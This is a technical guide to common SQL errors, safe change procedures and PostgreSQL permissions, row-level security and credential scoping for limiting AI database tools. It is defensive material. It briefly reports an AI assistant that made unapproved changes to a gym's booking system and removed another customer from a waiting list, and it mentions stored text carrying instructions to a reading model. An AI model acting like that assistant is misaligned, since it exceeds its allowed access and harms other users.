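An operator can follow most SELECT statements by reading their clauses in a fixed order, which differs from the order in which they are written. FROM and JOIN assemble the rows. WHERE removes some of them, GROUP BY collects the rest into groups, and functions such as SUM and COUNT calculate a value for each group. ORDER BY and LIMIT come last. The database may run the query differently to save time, but it must return the same result.

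Take two of the shop's orders, one for 100 euros that went out in two parcels, and one for 50 euros that went out in one. The owner asks for the value of the orders that have shipped, and the tool writes:

```sql
SELECT SUM(orders.amount)
FROM orders
JOIN shipments ON shipments.order_id = orders.id;
```

The join produces one row for each matching pair of order and shipment:

| orders.id | orders.amount | shipments.id |
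|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 11 |
| 1 | 100 | 12 |
| 2 | 50 | 13 |

SUM then adds up the middle column and returns 250 instead of 150. Each part of the statement looks reasonable, and the join condition is correct. Only someone who knows that an order can have two shipments can see the mistake.

Counting the rows exposes it:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*), COUNT(DISTINCT orders.id)
FROM orders
JOIN shipments ON shipments.order_id = orders.id;
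```

The result has 3 rows but only 2 different orders, so at least one order appears more than once. The operator should also compare the number of different orders with the number of orders in the table, because this join drops any order without a shipment. Dropping those orders is fine if the question is about shipped orders, but not if it is about all sales.

An obvious repair is `SUM(DISTINCT orders.amount)`, which returns 150 here. But DISTINCT removes duplicate amounts, not duplicate orders. If the shop ships a third order, also for 50 euros, the total should be 200, and the repaired statement still returns 150. Brass and Goldberg recommend a warning whenever DISTINCT appears inside SUM. In their students' work, DISTINCT was a typical wrong patch for duplicates that the student had noticed but not understood. A better statement doesn't multiply the rows in the first place:

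```sql
SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders
WHERE EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM shipments
              WHERE shipments.order_id = orders.id);
```

EXISTS only tests whether an order has a shipment, so each order stays a single row however many parcels it needed.

### An empty answer from one missing value

Now suppose that 940 of the shop's 1,000 orders have shipped, and the owner asks how many are still waiting. The tool writes:

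```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders
WHERE id NOT IN (SELECT order_id FROM shipments);
```

The answer should be 60. But last week an employee posted a catalogue to someone who hadn't ordered anything, so the parcel's order_id is NULL, SQL's marker for a missing value, and the statement now returns 0. The owner would be glad to hear that nothing is waiting, so this mistake is easy to accept.

boringSQL, a website about PostgreSQL, explains the mechanism. The database treats NOT IN as a chain of comparisons joined by AND. For order 7, the condition is that 7 differs from the first order number in the list, and from the next, and so on, down to the NULL. Nobody can say whether 7 differs from a missing value, so SQL gives that comparison a third truth value, unknown. A chain of ANDs that includes an unknown can come out as false or unknown, but never as true. WHERE keeps a row only if its condition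 is true, so it discards every order.

IN is less dangerous than NOT IN because it joins the comparisons with OR, so one match makes the condition true. If nothing matches and the list contains a NULL, the result is null rather than false, according to the PostgreSQL documentation. A plain IN drops the row either way, so the difference matters only when NOT reverses the test. This is standard SQL behavior, not a defect in one product. Brass and Goldberg describe a search for employees who aren't anybody's manager, which returns nobody because the company's president has no manager. They call it a trap that many SQL programmers don't know about.

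`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM shipments WHERE order_id IS NULL;` returns 1 and reveals the cause. The operator can also catch the mistake with addition. The shop has 940 shipped orders, 0 waiting and 1,000 in all, so 60 are missing. NOT EXISTS gives the right answer:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders
WHERE NOT EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM shipments
                  WHERE shipments.order_id = orders.id);
```

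It tests whether a matching shipment exists, and the catalogue's shipment matches no order. Another repair is to filter the NULLs out of the inner list, but this doesn't help when the missing value is on the other side of the comparison. For example, `WHERE region <> 'North'` leaves out every customer with no recorded region. The operator has to decide what the empty field means, and therefore whether those customers belong in the answer. If an order number should never be missing, the developer can declare the column NOT NULL, and the database will reject the catalogue's record when the employee tries to save it.

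### A DELETE that matches every order

The developer wants to remove the 12 test orders before the shop's accounts are due. The tool writes:

```sql
DELETE FROM orders
WHERE customer_id IN (SELECT customer_id FROM customers WHERE is_test);
```

This removes all 1,000 orders. The customers table has an id column but no customer_id column. When a database can't find a column in the inner SELECT's own tables, it looks in the surrounding statement, and orders does have a customer_id. For an order by customer 37, the inner SELECT therefore returns 37 once for each test customer, so 37 is in the list and the condition is true. The same happens for every other order, as long as the shop has at least one test customer.

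The database can't simply forbid this. PostgreSQL's *Subquery Expressions* says that a subquery can refer to the surrounding query, and the EXISTS conditions above do so when they mention orders.id. Brass and Goldberg report that a similar typing error puzzled a team of software engineers for quite some time. The team suspected a bug in the database because the query had produced no error message.

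Running the inner SELECT on its own exposes the mistake at once. With no surrounding statement to search, the database reports that customer_id doesn't exist. The operator can also replace DELETE with a count:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders
WHERE customer_id IN (SELECT customer_id FROM customers WHERE is_test);
```

It returns 1,000, and an operator who expects 12 will stop there. Writing the table's name in front of every column prevents the mistake, because the database rejects `SELECT customers.customer_id` when `customers` has no such column. Novices often leave these prefixes out. In the questionnaire by Miedema and colleagues, 13% of the answers omitted one where two joined tables had a column of the same name. That error does no harm, because the database rejects the query as ambiguous. The database accepts the DELETE, however, because only one of the two tables has a `customer_id`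 and the name is therefore unambiguous.

A foreign key, which is a declared link between tables, can change what a DELETE does. If the schema requires every shipment to refer to an existing order, then by default the whole DELETE fails if any of the orders it would remove has shipments. If the developer has declared the link with ON DELETE CASCADE, the database deletes the shipments along with the orders, but PostgreSQL reports only the number of deleted orders.

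### Testing a result

Participants in Sullivan and colleagues' experiment checked their repairs mostly by reading and running them. Thirteen of the 16 traced a candidate statement clause by clause, and 13 ran one to see whether the output looked right. Five ran parts of a statement separately, and three compared individual rows with the task. Such checks can find many errors, but they depend on the error showing up in the data at hand.

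A small test data set avoids this problem, because the operator can work out the right answer in advance. One participant built such a data set and ran the faulty statement on it, two said they would do so if they had more time, and another asked the model to write test cases. For the shop, four orders and five shipments in staging would be enough to test the questions above. One order is for 100 euros and has two shipments, two are for 50 euros with one shipment each, and one is for 70 euros with none. The fifth shipment has no order number. The correct answers are 200 euros for the shipped orders and one waiting order. The faulty join returns 300 for the shipped orders, SUM(DISTINCT) returns 150, and NOT IN finds no waiting orders.

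The test data need awkward cases like these. Jin and Zhu had to add an eleven-minute lap to a racing database to make a faulty benchmark answer return the wrong result. A statement can also work for months and then fail. Brass and Goldberg give the example of a condition that compares a column with the result of a subquery. It works while the subquery returns one row but stops with an error message once it returns two, for instance because a second customer with the same name has signed up.

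People who don't know SQL can do some of the checking too. They can compare a total with the accounts or the payment provider's statement, look up a few orders on the shop's administration page, and check that the parts add up to the whole. The following table shows how these checks and SQL checks apply to some common errors.

| Error | Check in SQL | Check without SQL |
|---|---|---|
| A join repeats orders | Compare the number of rows with the number of different ids | Compare the total with the accounts |
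| NOT IN meets a NULL | Count the NULLs in the inner list | Add shipped and waiting orders |
| A condition skips rows with an empty field | Count the rows where the field IS NULL | Add up the groups and compare with the whole |
| A subquery's column comes from the outer table | Run the subquery on its own | Have the tool count the affected rows first |
| LIMIT 1 hides a tie | Remove the LIMIT | Ask for the top ten with their counts |
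| The period starts or ends at the wrong hour | Show the earliest and latest rows, and look up the column's type | Look up an order from just after midnight on the first day |
| No row can satisfy the condition | Test each part of the condition separately | Look up a case that should be in the result |

The checks in the right-hand column can miss errors. A spot check can confirm that an order on a list is correct, but it rarely finds one that is missing from the list. It also often misses rare errors. If the join counts 30 of the shop's 1,000 orders twice, ten orders picked at random will include at least one of those 30 only about a quarter of the time. Even then, the person has to look at the rows behind the total to see the error, because the order looks normal on the administration page.

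A total can match by coincidence. Suppose the owner asks for all sales, and the tool uses the faulty join on two orders of 100 euros each. One order went out in two parcels and the other hasn't shipped. The join counts the shipped order twice and drops the other, so the total is 200 euros, which is correct. Next month's total will probably be wrong. The known total also has to come from a source other than the tool, which may make the same mistake in both answers.

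People who don't know SQL are at the greatest disadvantage when a statement changes data. For example, they can ask the tool how many rows a DELETE would remove, but they can't tell whether the tool counted those rows using the same condition that the DELETE will use.

### Making the change

An operator who can read SQL can do that comparison, and a fixed procedure makes it hard to skip.

1. Write down how many rows the change should affect, before seeing the tool's count. For the shop's test orders this is 12.
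2. Run the statement's condition as a SELECT and look at the rows as well as their number.
3. Open a transaction with BEGIN.
4. Run the change.
5. Compare the number of rows the database reports with the number from the first step, and check what remains.
6. Type COMMIT if everything agrees and ROLLBACK if it doesn't.

For the test orders, with the column name corrected, the steps in SQL are:

```sql
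SELECT * FROM orders
WHERE orders.customer_id IN
  (SELECT customers.id FROM customers WHERE customers.is_test);

BEGIN;

DELETE FROM orders
WHERE orders.customer_id IN
  (SELECT customers.id FROM customers WHERE customers.is_test);

SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders;   -- should be 988

COMMIT;                        -- or ROLLBACK
```

The operator has to send these statements one at a time. An operator who pastes the whole block into an editor and runs it commits the change before reading the count. The operator also has to decide what count to expect before seeing the actual one, because almost any number can seem reasonable afterwards. An operator with no expectation might accept 1,000 as the number of old test orders.

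Some connectors to AI tools can't keep a transaction open between calls, which leaves no pause before the COMMIT. In PostgreSQL, the comparison can go into the command itself:

```sql
DO $$
DECLARE
  n integer;
BEGIN
  DELETE FROM orders
  WHERE orders.customer_id IN
    (SELECT customers.id FROM customers WHERE customers.is_test);
  GET DIAGNOSTICS n = ROW_COUNT;
  IF n <> 12 THEN
    RAISE EXCEPTION 'Expected 12 rows, found %', n;
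  END IF;
END $$;
```

If the DELETE removes any number of orders other than 12, the exception stops the block and PostgreSQL undoes the deletion. The operator, not the tool, should supply the expected number. If a model gets that number by first counting rows using the same faulty condition as the DELETE, it will write 1,000 into the block, and the check will pass.

A matching count doesn't prove the change is right. The statement could delete the wrong 12 orders, which is why the procedure includes looking at the rows. An UPDATE could choose the right orders but give them the wrong amounts. In PostgreSQL, adding RETURNING * to the end of the statement displays the changed rows before the operator commits. On a busy table, somebody may place an order between the SELECT and the change, making the counts differ for a harmless reason. The operator can avoid this by copying the ids from the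 reviewed list and deleting only those orders.

ROLLBACK reverses only changes inside the database. If an UPDATE sets off a program that emails customers or refunds a payment, ROLLBACK does not undo the email or the refund. An operator therefore has to find out what else reacts to a change in the table, which neither the statement nor the row count shows.

### Structural changes

Whether ROLLBACK also covers CREATE, ALTER and DROP depends on the database system.

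| System | ALTER TABLE or DROP TABLE inside a transaction |
|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | ROLLBACK restores the old structure and data |
| SQL Server | ROLLBACK restores the old structure and data |
| SQLite | ROLLBACK restores the old structure and data |
| MySQL | The command commits immediately |
| Oracle | The command commits immediately |

Even systems that support rollback have exceptions. In PostgreSQL, DROP DATABASE and CREATE INDEX CONCURRENTLY, which builds an index while the table stays in use, cannot run inside a transaction. TRUNCATE, which empties a table, can mislead people because it resembles DELETE. PostgreSQL and SQL Server can roll it back, but MySQL and Oracle commit it immediately.

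In MySQL and Oracle, a structural command also commits whatever came before it in the transaction. Suppose the shop runs on MySQL, and a tool opens a transaction, deletes 1,000 orders by mistake and then adds a column to the customers table. The operator notices the count and types ROLLBACK. MySQL reports no error, but the orders are gone because adding the column committed the deletion. Operators of these systems should keep structural changes in a separate step, even if they are used to combining them with data changes in PostgreSQL.

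After the COMMIT, only a backup can recover the data in a dropped column, so it is safer to drop the column last. The developer can first rename created_at to something like created_at_old and leave it for a few weeks. If part of the website still needs the column, that part will fail soon after the rename, and the developer can quickly restore the original name without losing any dates.

### Query plans, locks and time limits

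A statement can return the right rows and still cause trouble by running too long or holding up other users. Before running a statement, an operator can put EXPLAIN in front of it. PostgreSQL then shows the query plan, which lists the steps it would take to run the statement and the estimated number of rows for each. The plan can also reveal mistakes. If an UPDATE is missing its WHERE clause, the plan shows a scan of the whole table with no filter. If a join has no condition, the database pairs every row of one table with every row of the other, and the row estimate becomes very large. Missing join conditions were the most common semantic error in Brass and Goldberg's exams, making up 21% of the semantic errors they detected.

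Unlike plain `EXPLAIN`, `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` runs the statement to measure it, so `EXPLAIN ANALYZE DELETE ...` deletes the rows. An operator who wants the measurement without deleting the rows has to put the statement between `BEGIN` and `ROLLBACK`.

An operator can also use plans to see why one of two similar statements is much slower. boringSQL compared ways to find orders from customers who aren't on a VIP list, with 200,000 orders and 1,000 VIPs. PostgreSQL 18 ran the NOT EXISTS version as an efficient join. With NOT IN, it had to test each order against the list in a separate filter, because NOT IN treats NULLs differently. According to boringSQL, on large tables the first can take milliseconds and the second minutes. In March 2026, PostgreSQL's developers merged a change for version 19 that removes this disadvantage when the database can prove that neither side contains a NULL. The change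 doesn't affect results, so NOT IN still returns no rows if the list contains a NULL.

Locks keep two users from changing the same data at once. In PostgreSQL, an UPDATE locks the rows it changes until the transaction ends. Other users can still read the old values, but they must wait to change those rows. In SQL Server's default configuration, readers may have to wait as well. The procedure for a safe change can therefore hold up other users. If an operator types BEGIN, runs an UPDATE on the orders table and goes to lunch before typing COMMIT, the shop's staff can't edit those orders until the operator comes back. The same happens when a tool opens a transaction and then waits for a person's approval.

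Dropping a column takes a stronger lock, which in PostgreSQL also blocks reads. The command usually runs in an instant, but it first has to wait for every statement already using the table. If one of those is a long report, every new request from the website queues behind the command. The shop can be down until the report finishes, even though the column has not been dropped yet.

Time limits contain this kind of damage:

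```sql
SET lock_timeout = '2s';
SET statement_timeout = '30s';
SET idle_in_transaction_session_timeout = '5min';
```

With these settings, PostgreSQL cancels a statement that has waited two seconds for a lock or run for thirty seconds. It also ends a session that has left a transaction open and idle for five minutes, which rolls the transaction back. All three limits are off by default. A tool can switch them off again with another SET, so they protect only against accidents. They also don't stop a mistake that runs quickly. The DELETE with the wrong column name would probably remove the shop's 1,000 orders in well under a second.

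## How do roles, grants and scoped credentials limit a tool?

PostgreSQL checks each statement against the permissions of the identity that sent it, so it can reject a DELETE that would finish in under a second, too fast for a time limit to stop. Under the principle of least privilege, each identity gets only the permissions its task needs. If the shop's AI tool only answers questions about sales, it doesn't need permission to delete orders, and without it, no mistake in the tool's SQL can delete one.

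Six cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US say strict adherence to this principle is critical for AI agents. Their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), advises organisations never to give such systems broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would be unlikely to include changing a business's live orders.

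### A separate role for the tool

PostgreSQL attaches permissions to roles, which are database identities. According to PostgreSQL's *Privileges*, only the owner of a new table or a superuser (an administrator whom the database exempts from permission checks) can do anything with it at first. Every other role needs a grant, which is a permission to perform one kind of operation on one object. Suppose the shop's developer wants a tool to answer questions about orders and to clear out test orders:

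```sql
CREATE ROLE shop_tool LOGIN;

GRANT SELECT (id, region, is_test) ON customers TO shop_tool;
GRANT SELECT ON orders, shipments TO shop_tool;
GRANT DELETE ON orders TO shop_tool;
```

Once the developer sets a password, the tool can log in as shop_tool. It can read three columns of the customers table, but a statement that selects the customers' names fails with a permission error. It can't insert or update anything. Limits on reading matter even for a tool that never writes, because text stored in a database can contain instructions to the model that reads it.

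These grants don't limit which rows the tool can delete. The DELETE with the misnamed column still removes all 1,000 orders, because the permission covers the whole table. A grant on one column doesn't limit the rows either. With `GRANT UPDATE (region) ON customers`, a tool could correct one customer's region or overwrite everyone's.

A grant that looks narrower can be more dangerous. Crunchy Data's *Privileges*, from a hosted copy of the PostgreSQL manual, explains that a role also needs SELECT to refer to existing values in an UPDATE or DELETE. If the developer had granted DELETE on orders without SELECT, the tool could not run `DELETE FROM orders WHERE id = 7`, because the condition reads the id. It could still run `DELETE FROM orders;`, which empties the table without referring to any existing values.

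According to Crunchy Data's copy of the manual's page on GRANT, the right to drop a table or change its structure belongs to the table's owner and can't be granted or revoked separately. A tool that adds or removes columns therefore has to act as the owner, either directly or as a member of the owning role. The owner can revoke some of its own permissions, such as DELETE, to guard against accidents, but it can always grant them back to itself, so this doesn't confine a tool that connects as the owner.

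Functions stored in the database can also let a tool do more than its table permissions allow. By default, PostgreSQL lets every role run a new function, and a function marked SECURITY DEFINER runs with its owner's permissions. A tool that has only SELECT can therefore change data by calling such a function. The developer has to find these functions and revoke the permission to run them.

### A rule for individual rows

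Row-level security adds a condition that the database checks for each row. The developer can let shop_tool read every order but delete only those of test customers:

```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY tool_reads ON orders
  FOR SELECT TO shop_tool
  USING (true);

CREATE POLICY tool_deletes ON orders
  FOR DELETE TO shop_tool
  USING (orders.customer_id IN
    (SELECT customers.id FROM customers WHERE customers.is_test));
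```

Now the tool sends the faulty statement again:

```sql
DELETE FROM orders
WHERE customer_id IN (SELECT customer_id FROM customers WHERE is_test);
```

The statement's own condition is true for all 1,000 orders, but the policy's condition is true only for the 12 test orders. PostgreSQL deletes a row only if both conditions are true, so it deletes those 12 orders and leaves the other 988.

The database doesn't report an error, though. The operator expected 12 deletions and sees 12, so the statement looks correct. If somebody later reuses it under a login that the policy doesn't cover, it will delete every order. Counting the rows first still exposes the mistake, because the tool is allowed to read all 1,000 orders.

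For the policy to work, shop_tool must be able to read the is_test column in the customers table but not change it. According to PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, a policy's condition runs with the permissions of whoever sends the statement, so if shop_tool couldn't read is_test, every DELETE it sent on orders would fail. If it had UPDATE permission on is_test, it could mark every customer as a test customer, and the policy would then allow it to delete all 1,000 orders.

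Enabling row-level security also affects the table's other users. If a role is subject to the rules but has no policy, its queries return no rows. If the shop's website connects under its own role, shop_web, that role needs a policy too, for example `CREATE POLICY web_all ON orders TO shop_web USING (true);`. Without one, the website would show customers an empty order history and report no error.

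The protection also depends on which identity the tool uses:

| Identity the tool connects under | Orders the faulty DELETE removes |
|---|---|
| shop_tool | 12 |
| A role with the same grants and the BYPASSRLS attribute | 1,000 |
| The owner of the orders table | 1,000 |
| A superuser | 1,000 |

An operator can easily end up in one of the last three rows by accident. The password in an app's configuration file often belongs to the owner, because the app used the same login to create its tables. Supabase gives each project a service role for back-end programs, and that role bypasses row-level security. To see which case applies, the operator can have the tool run these statements over its own connection:

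```sql
SELECT rolname, rolsuper, rolbypassrls
FROM pg_roles WHERE rolname = current_user;

SELECT tableowner FROM pg_tables WHERE tablename = 'orders';
```

The first should show shop_tool with "false" in both other columns, and the second should name a different role.

The developer can also apply the rules to the table's owner with `ALTER TABLE orders FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;`. Both policies above apply only to shop_tool, so the owner would then see no orders until it had its own policy. The owner can switch the rules off again, and the command has no effect on superusers or roles with BYPASSRLS. Bytebase's *Postgres Row Level Security (RLS)*, a how-to guide from a software vendor, implies that FORCE binds superusers, but the PostgreSQL manual says that they "always bypass" row security. A developer who relied on the guide could connect a tool as superuser and wrongly believe that the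 policy still protected the orders.

An older policy can also undo the new one. PostgreSQL normally combines policies with OR, so if an existing policy for all roles has the condition `true`, the tool can delete every order again. Declaring the new policy AS RESTRICTIVE prevents this, because a row must then satisfy it in addition to any other policy that allows the deletion. The role still needs at least one ordinary policy that permits the operation, since restrictive policies only narrow access.

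Row-level security doesn't cover TRUNCATE, the command that empties a table. The grants above don't let the tool use it, but `GRANT ALL` would have. Links between tables are another exception. With ON DELETE CASCADE, deleting a test order also deletes its shipments, even though shop_tool has no permission to delete shipments, because PostgreSQL performs that deletion with the owner's rights.

### Views, read-only connections and limits on size

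For a tool that only answers questions, a view may be simpler than a policy. A view is a stored SELECT that other statements can use like a table:

```sql
CREATE VIEW real_orders AS
SELECT orders.id, orders.amount, orders.created_at, customers.region
FROM orders
JOIN customers ON customers.id = orders.customer_id
WHERE customers.is_test = false;

CREATE ROLE report_tool LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON real_orders TO report_tool;
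```

PostgreSQL normally reads a view's underlying tables with the permissions of the view's owner, so report_tool can query the real_orders view without a grant on orders or customers. The view exposes no names, and a count of its rows returns 988. Because the view defines which orders are "real", the restriction also prevents the model from silently using a wrong definition.

The same default can expose rows that a policy is meant to hide from report_tool. If the owner of the orders table also owns the view, the view ignores that policy. Since version 15, a developer can create a view with the security_invoker option, which makes PostgreSQL check the reader's permissions instead. The reader then needs its own grants on the tables.

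Some operators rely on a read-only connection. `ALTER ROLE report_tool SET default_transaction_read_only = on;` makes PostgreSQL reject changes in the role's transactions by default, but a tool can override this by opening a transaction with `BEGIN READ WRITE`. The override makes little difference if the role has no write permissions. A stricter option is a read replica, a second server that continuously copies the main one and accepts no writes from anyone, though its data can be slightly out of date. Neither arrangement limits what the tool reads, so it could still put the whole customer list into an answer.

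The developer can attach time limits to the role in the same way, but the tool can override those too. An administrator can also limit the role's simultaneous connections with `ALTER ROLE report_tool CONNECTION LIMIT 2;`. The tool can't raise that limit, so even if it runs out of control, it at least can't use up all the connections the website needs.

PostgreSQL has no setting for how many rows a role may change at once. A developer can write a trigger, code the database runs automatically after a change, that raises an error if shop_tool deletes more than 50 orders in one statement. The error makes PostgreSQL undo the deletion, so the 1,000-row DELETE fails, but the tool could respond by deleting the orders 50 at a time. A connector can also cap the number of rows it returns to the model. The cap limits how much data a single answer can leak, but it doesn't limit how much work the database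 does, because a SUM over every order returns only one row.

### Fixed operations and work on a copy

With all these measures the tool still writes its own SQL. Alternatively, the developer can write the statement in advance and let the model supply only a value:

```sql
CREATE FUNCTION delete_test_order(order_number integer) RETURNS void
LANGUAGE sql SECURITY DEFINER
SET search_path = public, pg_temp
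AS $$
  DELETE FROM orders
  WHERE orders.id = order_number
    AND orders.customer_id IN
      (SELECT customers.id FROM customers WHERE customers.is_test);
$$;

REVOKE EXECUTE ON FUNCTION delete_test_order(integer) FROM PUBLIC;
GRANT EXECUTE ON FUNCTION delete_test_order(integer) TO cleanup_tool;
```

The role cleanup_tool needs no permissions on the tables, because the function runs with its owner's permissions. The search_path setting keeps a caller from substituting a temporary table called orders. The model can't leave out the WHERE clause or misname a column, and even if it calls the function for every order number, it deletes only the 12 test orders. It can still pick the wrong test order. It can't do anything the developer didn't foresee, such as deleting only the test orders from before June, unless it first gets their order numbers from somewhere.

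*Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) describes a system at CLEARSY, a French company that works on railway safety. The model Claude can reach a railway simulator's database only through a connector with defined, logged operations, such as listing the tables or updating one entry. Claude can propose rules and scenarios, but a separate checking program and human reviewers must accept them before they become official. The software has rejected one generated scenario that had valid syntax but broke the rules. The paper is the company's own progress report and gives no error rates.

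CLEARSY's list of operations also includes one that resets the database. Restricting a model to fixed operations does not protect data that one of those operations can delete, as a `delete_all_orders` function would. CLEARSY's protection comes mainly from keeping the authoritative rules and scenarios out of the model's direct control.

A tool can also work on a copy of the database, which some hosting companies create on request and call a branch. If the tool deletes all 1,000 orders there, the developer can make a new copy. After the tool tests a statement on the copy, the developer can review it and run it on production personally. But the copy may hold the same customer names as the original, so it needs the same limits on reading. Using a copy protects production only if the tool has no production password. Changes to the copy's structure can still reach production later, as they do when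 somebody publishes a Replit app.

### Credentials that reach past the database

Roles and policies apply only to requests that pass through the database. The shop's tables are stored on a volume, a virtual disk that the hosting company manages through its own control panel and programming interface. The panel and interface use separate credentials, often a token, which is a long string that a program presents in place of a password. A program with a token that can delete the volume can destroy all three tables without sending PostgreSQL any SQL, so no grant can prevent it. The software company PocketOS lost data this way.

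Other hosting permissions can be nearly as dangerous. A token that can reset the database administrator's password lets the tool log in as the administrator. A token that can restore backups could overwrite today's orders with last month's. If it can also delete backups, a single mistake can erase the data along with its backups, which should therefore be kept in an account the token can't access.

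An operator therefore has to check what the tool can do at the hosting company as well as in the database. On Supabase, this includes limiting the tool to a single project. With a coding agent, the operator also has to check the project's files, because the agent can often read them. If one contains the owner's password or a hosting token, the agent can use that credential, whatever role the developer meant the agent to have.

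### Shared accounts and inherited permissions

Suppose the shop's website, its nightly report and its AI tool all log in as shop_app. The role must then have every permission that any of them needs, so the tool gets the website's right to change orders. The developer also can't block the tool without taking down the website. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that when organisations share keys between agents, leave them unchanged or protect them badly, attackers can steal the keys and act under a trusted identity.

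Separate roles can still gain unintended permissions. In PostgreSQL, a role can be a member of another role and use its permissions. Suppose the developer makes shop_tool a member of a role called staff to save a few grants. A year later, somebody allows staff to update the customers table so that employees can correct addresses. The tool can now change is_test, and therefore which orders its own policy lets it delete, although nobody has changed shop_tool itself. If shop_tool becomes a member of the role that owns the orders table, PostgreSQL treats it as an owner and stops applying the policy. Members don't automatically inherit superuser status, but a member of a superuser role can usually adopt it by switching to that role with SET ROLE.

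When a tool serves several people, someone must also decide whose permissions it uses. If it always connects under its own role, an employee who isn't allowed to delete orders can ask the tool to delete them. Security specialists use the term "confused deputy" for a program with extensive rights that acts for somebody with fewer. In one of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios, an insider asks an agent that installs security patches to "clean up the firewall logs" as well. The agent deletes the logs because it has permission to, even though the insider doesn't belong to the IT group.

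Connecting under the user's own login, as Copilot in Management Studio does by default, avoids this but lets the tool do everything the user can. It is safer to require both permissions, so that a request succeeds only if the person may make it and the tool may carry it out. Somebody has to build that check into the connector or the database, and it has to run for every request. The agencies describe systems that check only at startup, where an attacker can exploit an authorization that is no longer valid.

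In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed a case that shows what can happen without such a check. According to ABC News, an AI assistant made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse this. The Directorate presents the case as an agent pursuing its goal in an unintended way, but the system also seems to have let one customer's assistant change another customer's place. A rule restricting each customer to their own bookings would have prevented the removal.

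### Expiry, revocation and the audit trail

A permission can outlive the job that required it. The agencies recommend credentials that expire when a job is complete, and revoking any additional rights as soon as a subtask ends. In PostgreSQL, `ALTER ROLE shop_tool VALID UNTIL '2026-10-08 18:00';` sets an expiry time for the role's password. The database checks the time only at login, however, so a session that is already open continues. To cut a tool off at once, an administrator has to do two things:

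```sql
ALTER ROLE shop_tool NOLOGIN;

SELECT pg_terminate_backend(pid)
FROM pg_stat_activity WHERE usename = 'shop_tool';
```

The first statement blocks new logins and the second ends the open sessions. To remove only one permission, an administrator can use REVOKE, which takes effect from the tool's next statement.

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested this kind of expiry with coding agents, which work on files. One version of the system gave an agent temporary access to a file and withdrew it when the subtask ended. The other gave the same access at the same moment but never withdrew it. The first rejected all ten later attempts to use the old access, and the second permitted all ten. That difference follows almost entirely from the design, since the second version never revoked anything. More usefully, both versions completed the tasks equally well, so revoking access did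 no harm in these tests. The experiment doesn't measure how often agents reuse leftover permissions in ordinary work.

Separate roles also make it possible to reconstruct what a tool did. If an assistant works under an administrator's login, the database's log can show the same name for statements the administrator typed and those the model wrote. If the tool has its own role, the log distinguishes the two but doesn't show who made the request, so the connector has to record that person and the wording of the request along with the statement.

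PostgreSQL can log every statement that a role sends if a superuser runs `ALTER ROLE shop_tool SET log_statement = 'all';`. An ordinary role can't switch this logging off, though it can switch off the time limits. The agencies advise against giving agents write access to logs. They also warn that if an attacker controls an agent, its log can still look legitimate because every entry carries a trusted name.

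Standards for identifying and authorising AI agents are still in progress. The US standards institute NIST opened a consultation in February with a draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NIST (2026) asked how organisations identify agents, authorise them and keep records that prove who did what. The draft received more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). The project page, NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments and offers no finished guide. Operators can create a separate role for a tool without waiting for one. In a post about the responses, NIST describes many of the problems as ones that have troubled identity management for decades.

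### What narrow permissions cost

The shop_tool role can't delete a real order that a customer has cancelled or correct a misspelt region. Whenever such a change is needed, somebody has to make it by hand or extend the role's permissions. Extending them is quicker, so after a few requests the role may have more rights than anybody would have given it at the start. In the agencies' scenario of a purchasing agent, the organisation grants broad access to "reduce friction" and never reviews it.

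Permissions for a general-purpose tool are hard to set, partly because nobody knows in advance what the tool will have to do. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, contrast such tools with phone apps, whose developers can declare the permissions for a fixed set of functions. An agent asked to comment on one issue in a software project needs only write access to that issue's comment box. If the user then asks for a summary, the minimum access the agent needs changes. A database role that covers both tasks gives more access than either one needs, and working out the right permissions from the wording of each request is an unsolved research problem.

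Restrictions can stop an agent from doing legitimate work. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested IsolateGPT, an earlier system that isolates an agent's tools from each other. It completed up to 34% fewer tasks than an unrestricted agent and wrongly blocked up to 20% of legitimate actions on tasks with several tools. Their own system, SEAgent, blocked every attack in their tests and completed about as many tasks as the unrestricted agent. Restrictions therefore don't have to make an agent much less useful, but these are benchmark results from the people who built SEAgent. It also needs somebody to label each tool and data source and to write the rules. Neither system's results transfer directly to database grants, which restrict different things.

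Permissions also need maintenance. If the developer adds a discounts table, shop_tool can't read it until someone grants it access, and in the meantime the tool may calculate revenue without the discounts. Row-level rules can also cause silent errors. If the tool could read only orders from the North region, a query for total sales would return the North's total without any warning. In PostgreSQL, running `SET row_security = off;` makes a query that a policy would have filtered fail with an error instead of returning partial results.

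The hardest cost to avoid is expertise. Suppose the developer, or an AI tool writing the policy on request, makes the familiar mistake inside the rule itself:

```sql
CREATE POLICY tool_deletes ON orders
  FOR DELETE TO shop_tool
  USING (customer_id IN
    (SELECT customer_id FROM customers WHERE is_test));
```

PostgreSQL accepts this policy. The inner customer_id again refers to the orders table, so the condition is true for every order, and the policy allows damage to all 1,000 rows instead of the intended 12. Somebody who can't spot the error in a DELETE won't spot it in a policy either. That includes owners who leave their policies to an app builder, and they need a working limit most.

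Still, writing permissions requires this knowledge less often than reviewing statements does, because a specialist can write a role once and it then applies to every statement from every user, including users nobody is watching. The simplest measure, a separate read-only role that doesn't own the tables, takes a few lines and blocks few legitimate requests to a tool that answers questions. Row-level rules and fixed operations take more work and make sense mainly where a tool has to write.

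Whoever writes the rule should test it by trying something that ought to fail. On a staging copy, an administrator can take on the tool's role and attempt the worst case:

```sql
BEGIN;
SET ROLE shop_tool;
DELETE FROM orders;
ROLLBACK;
```

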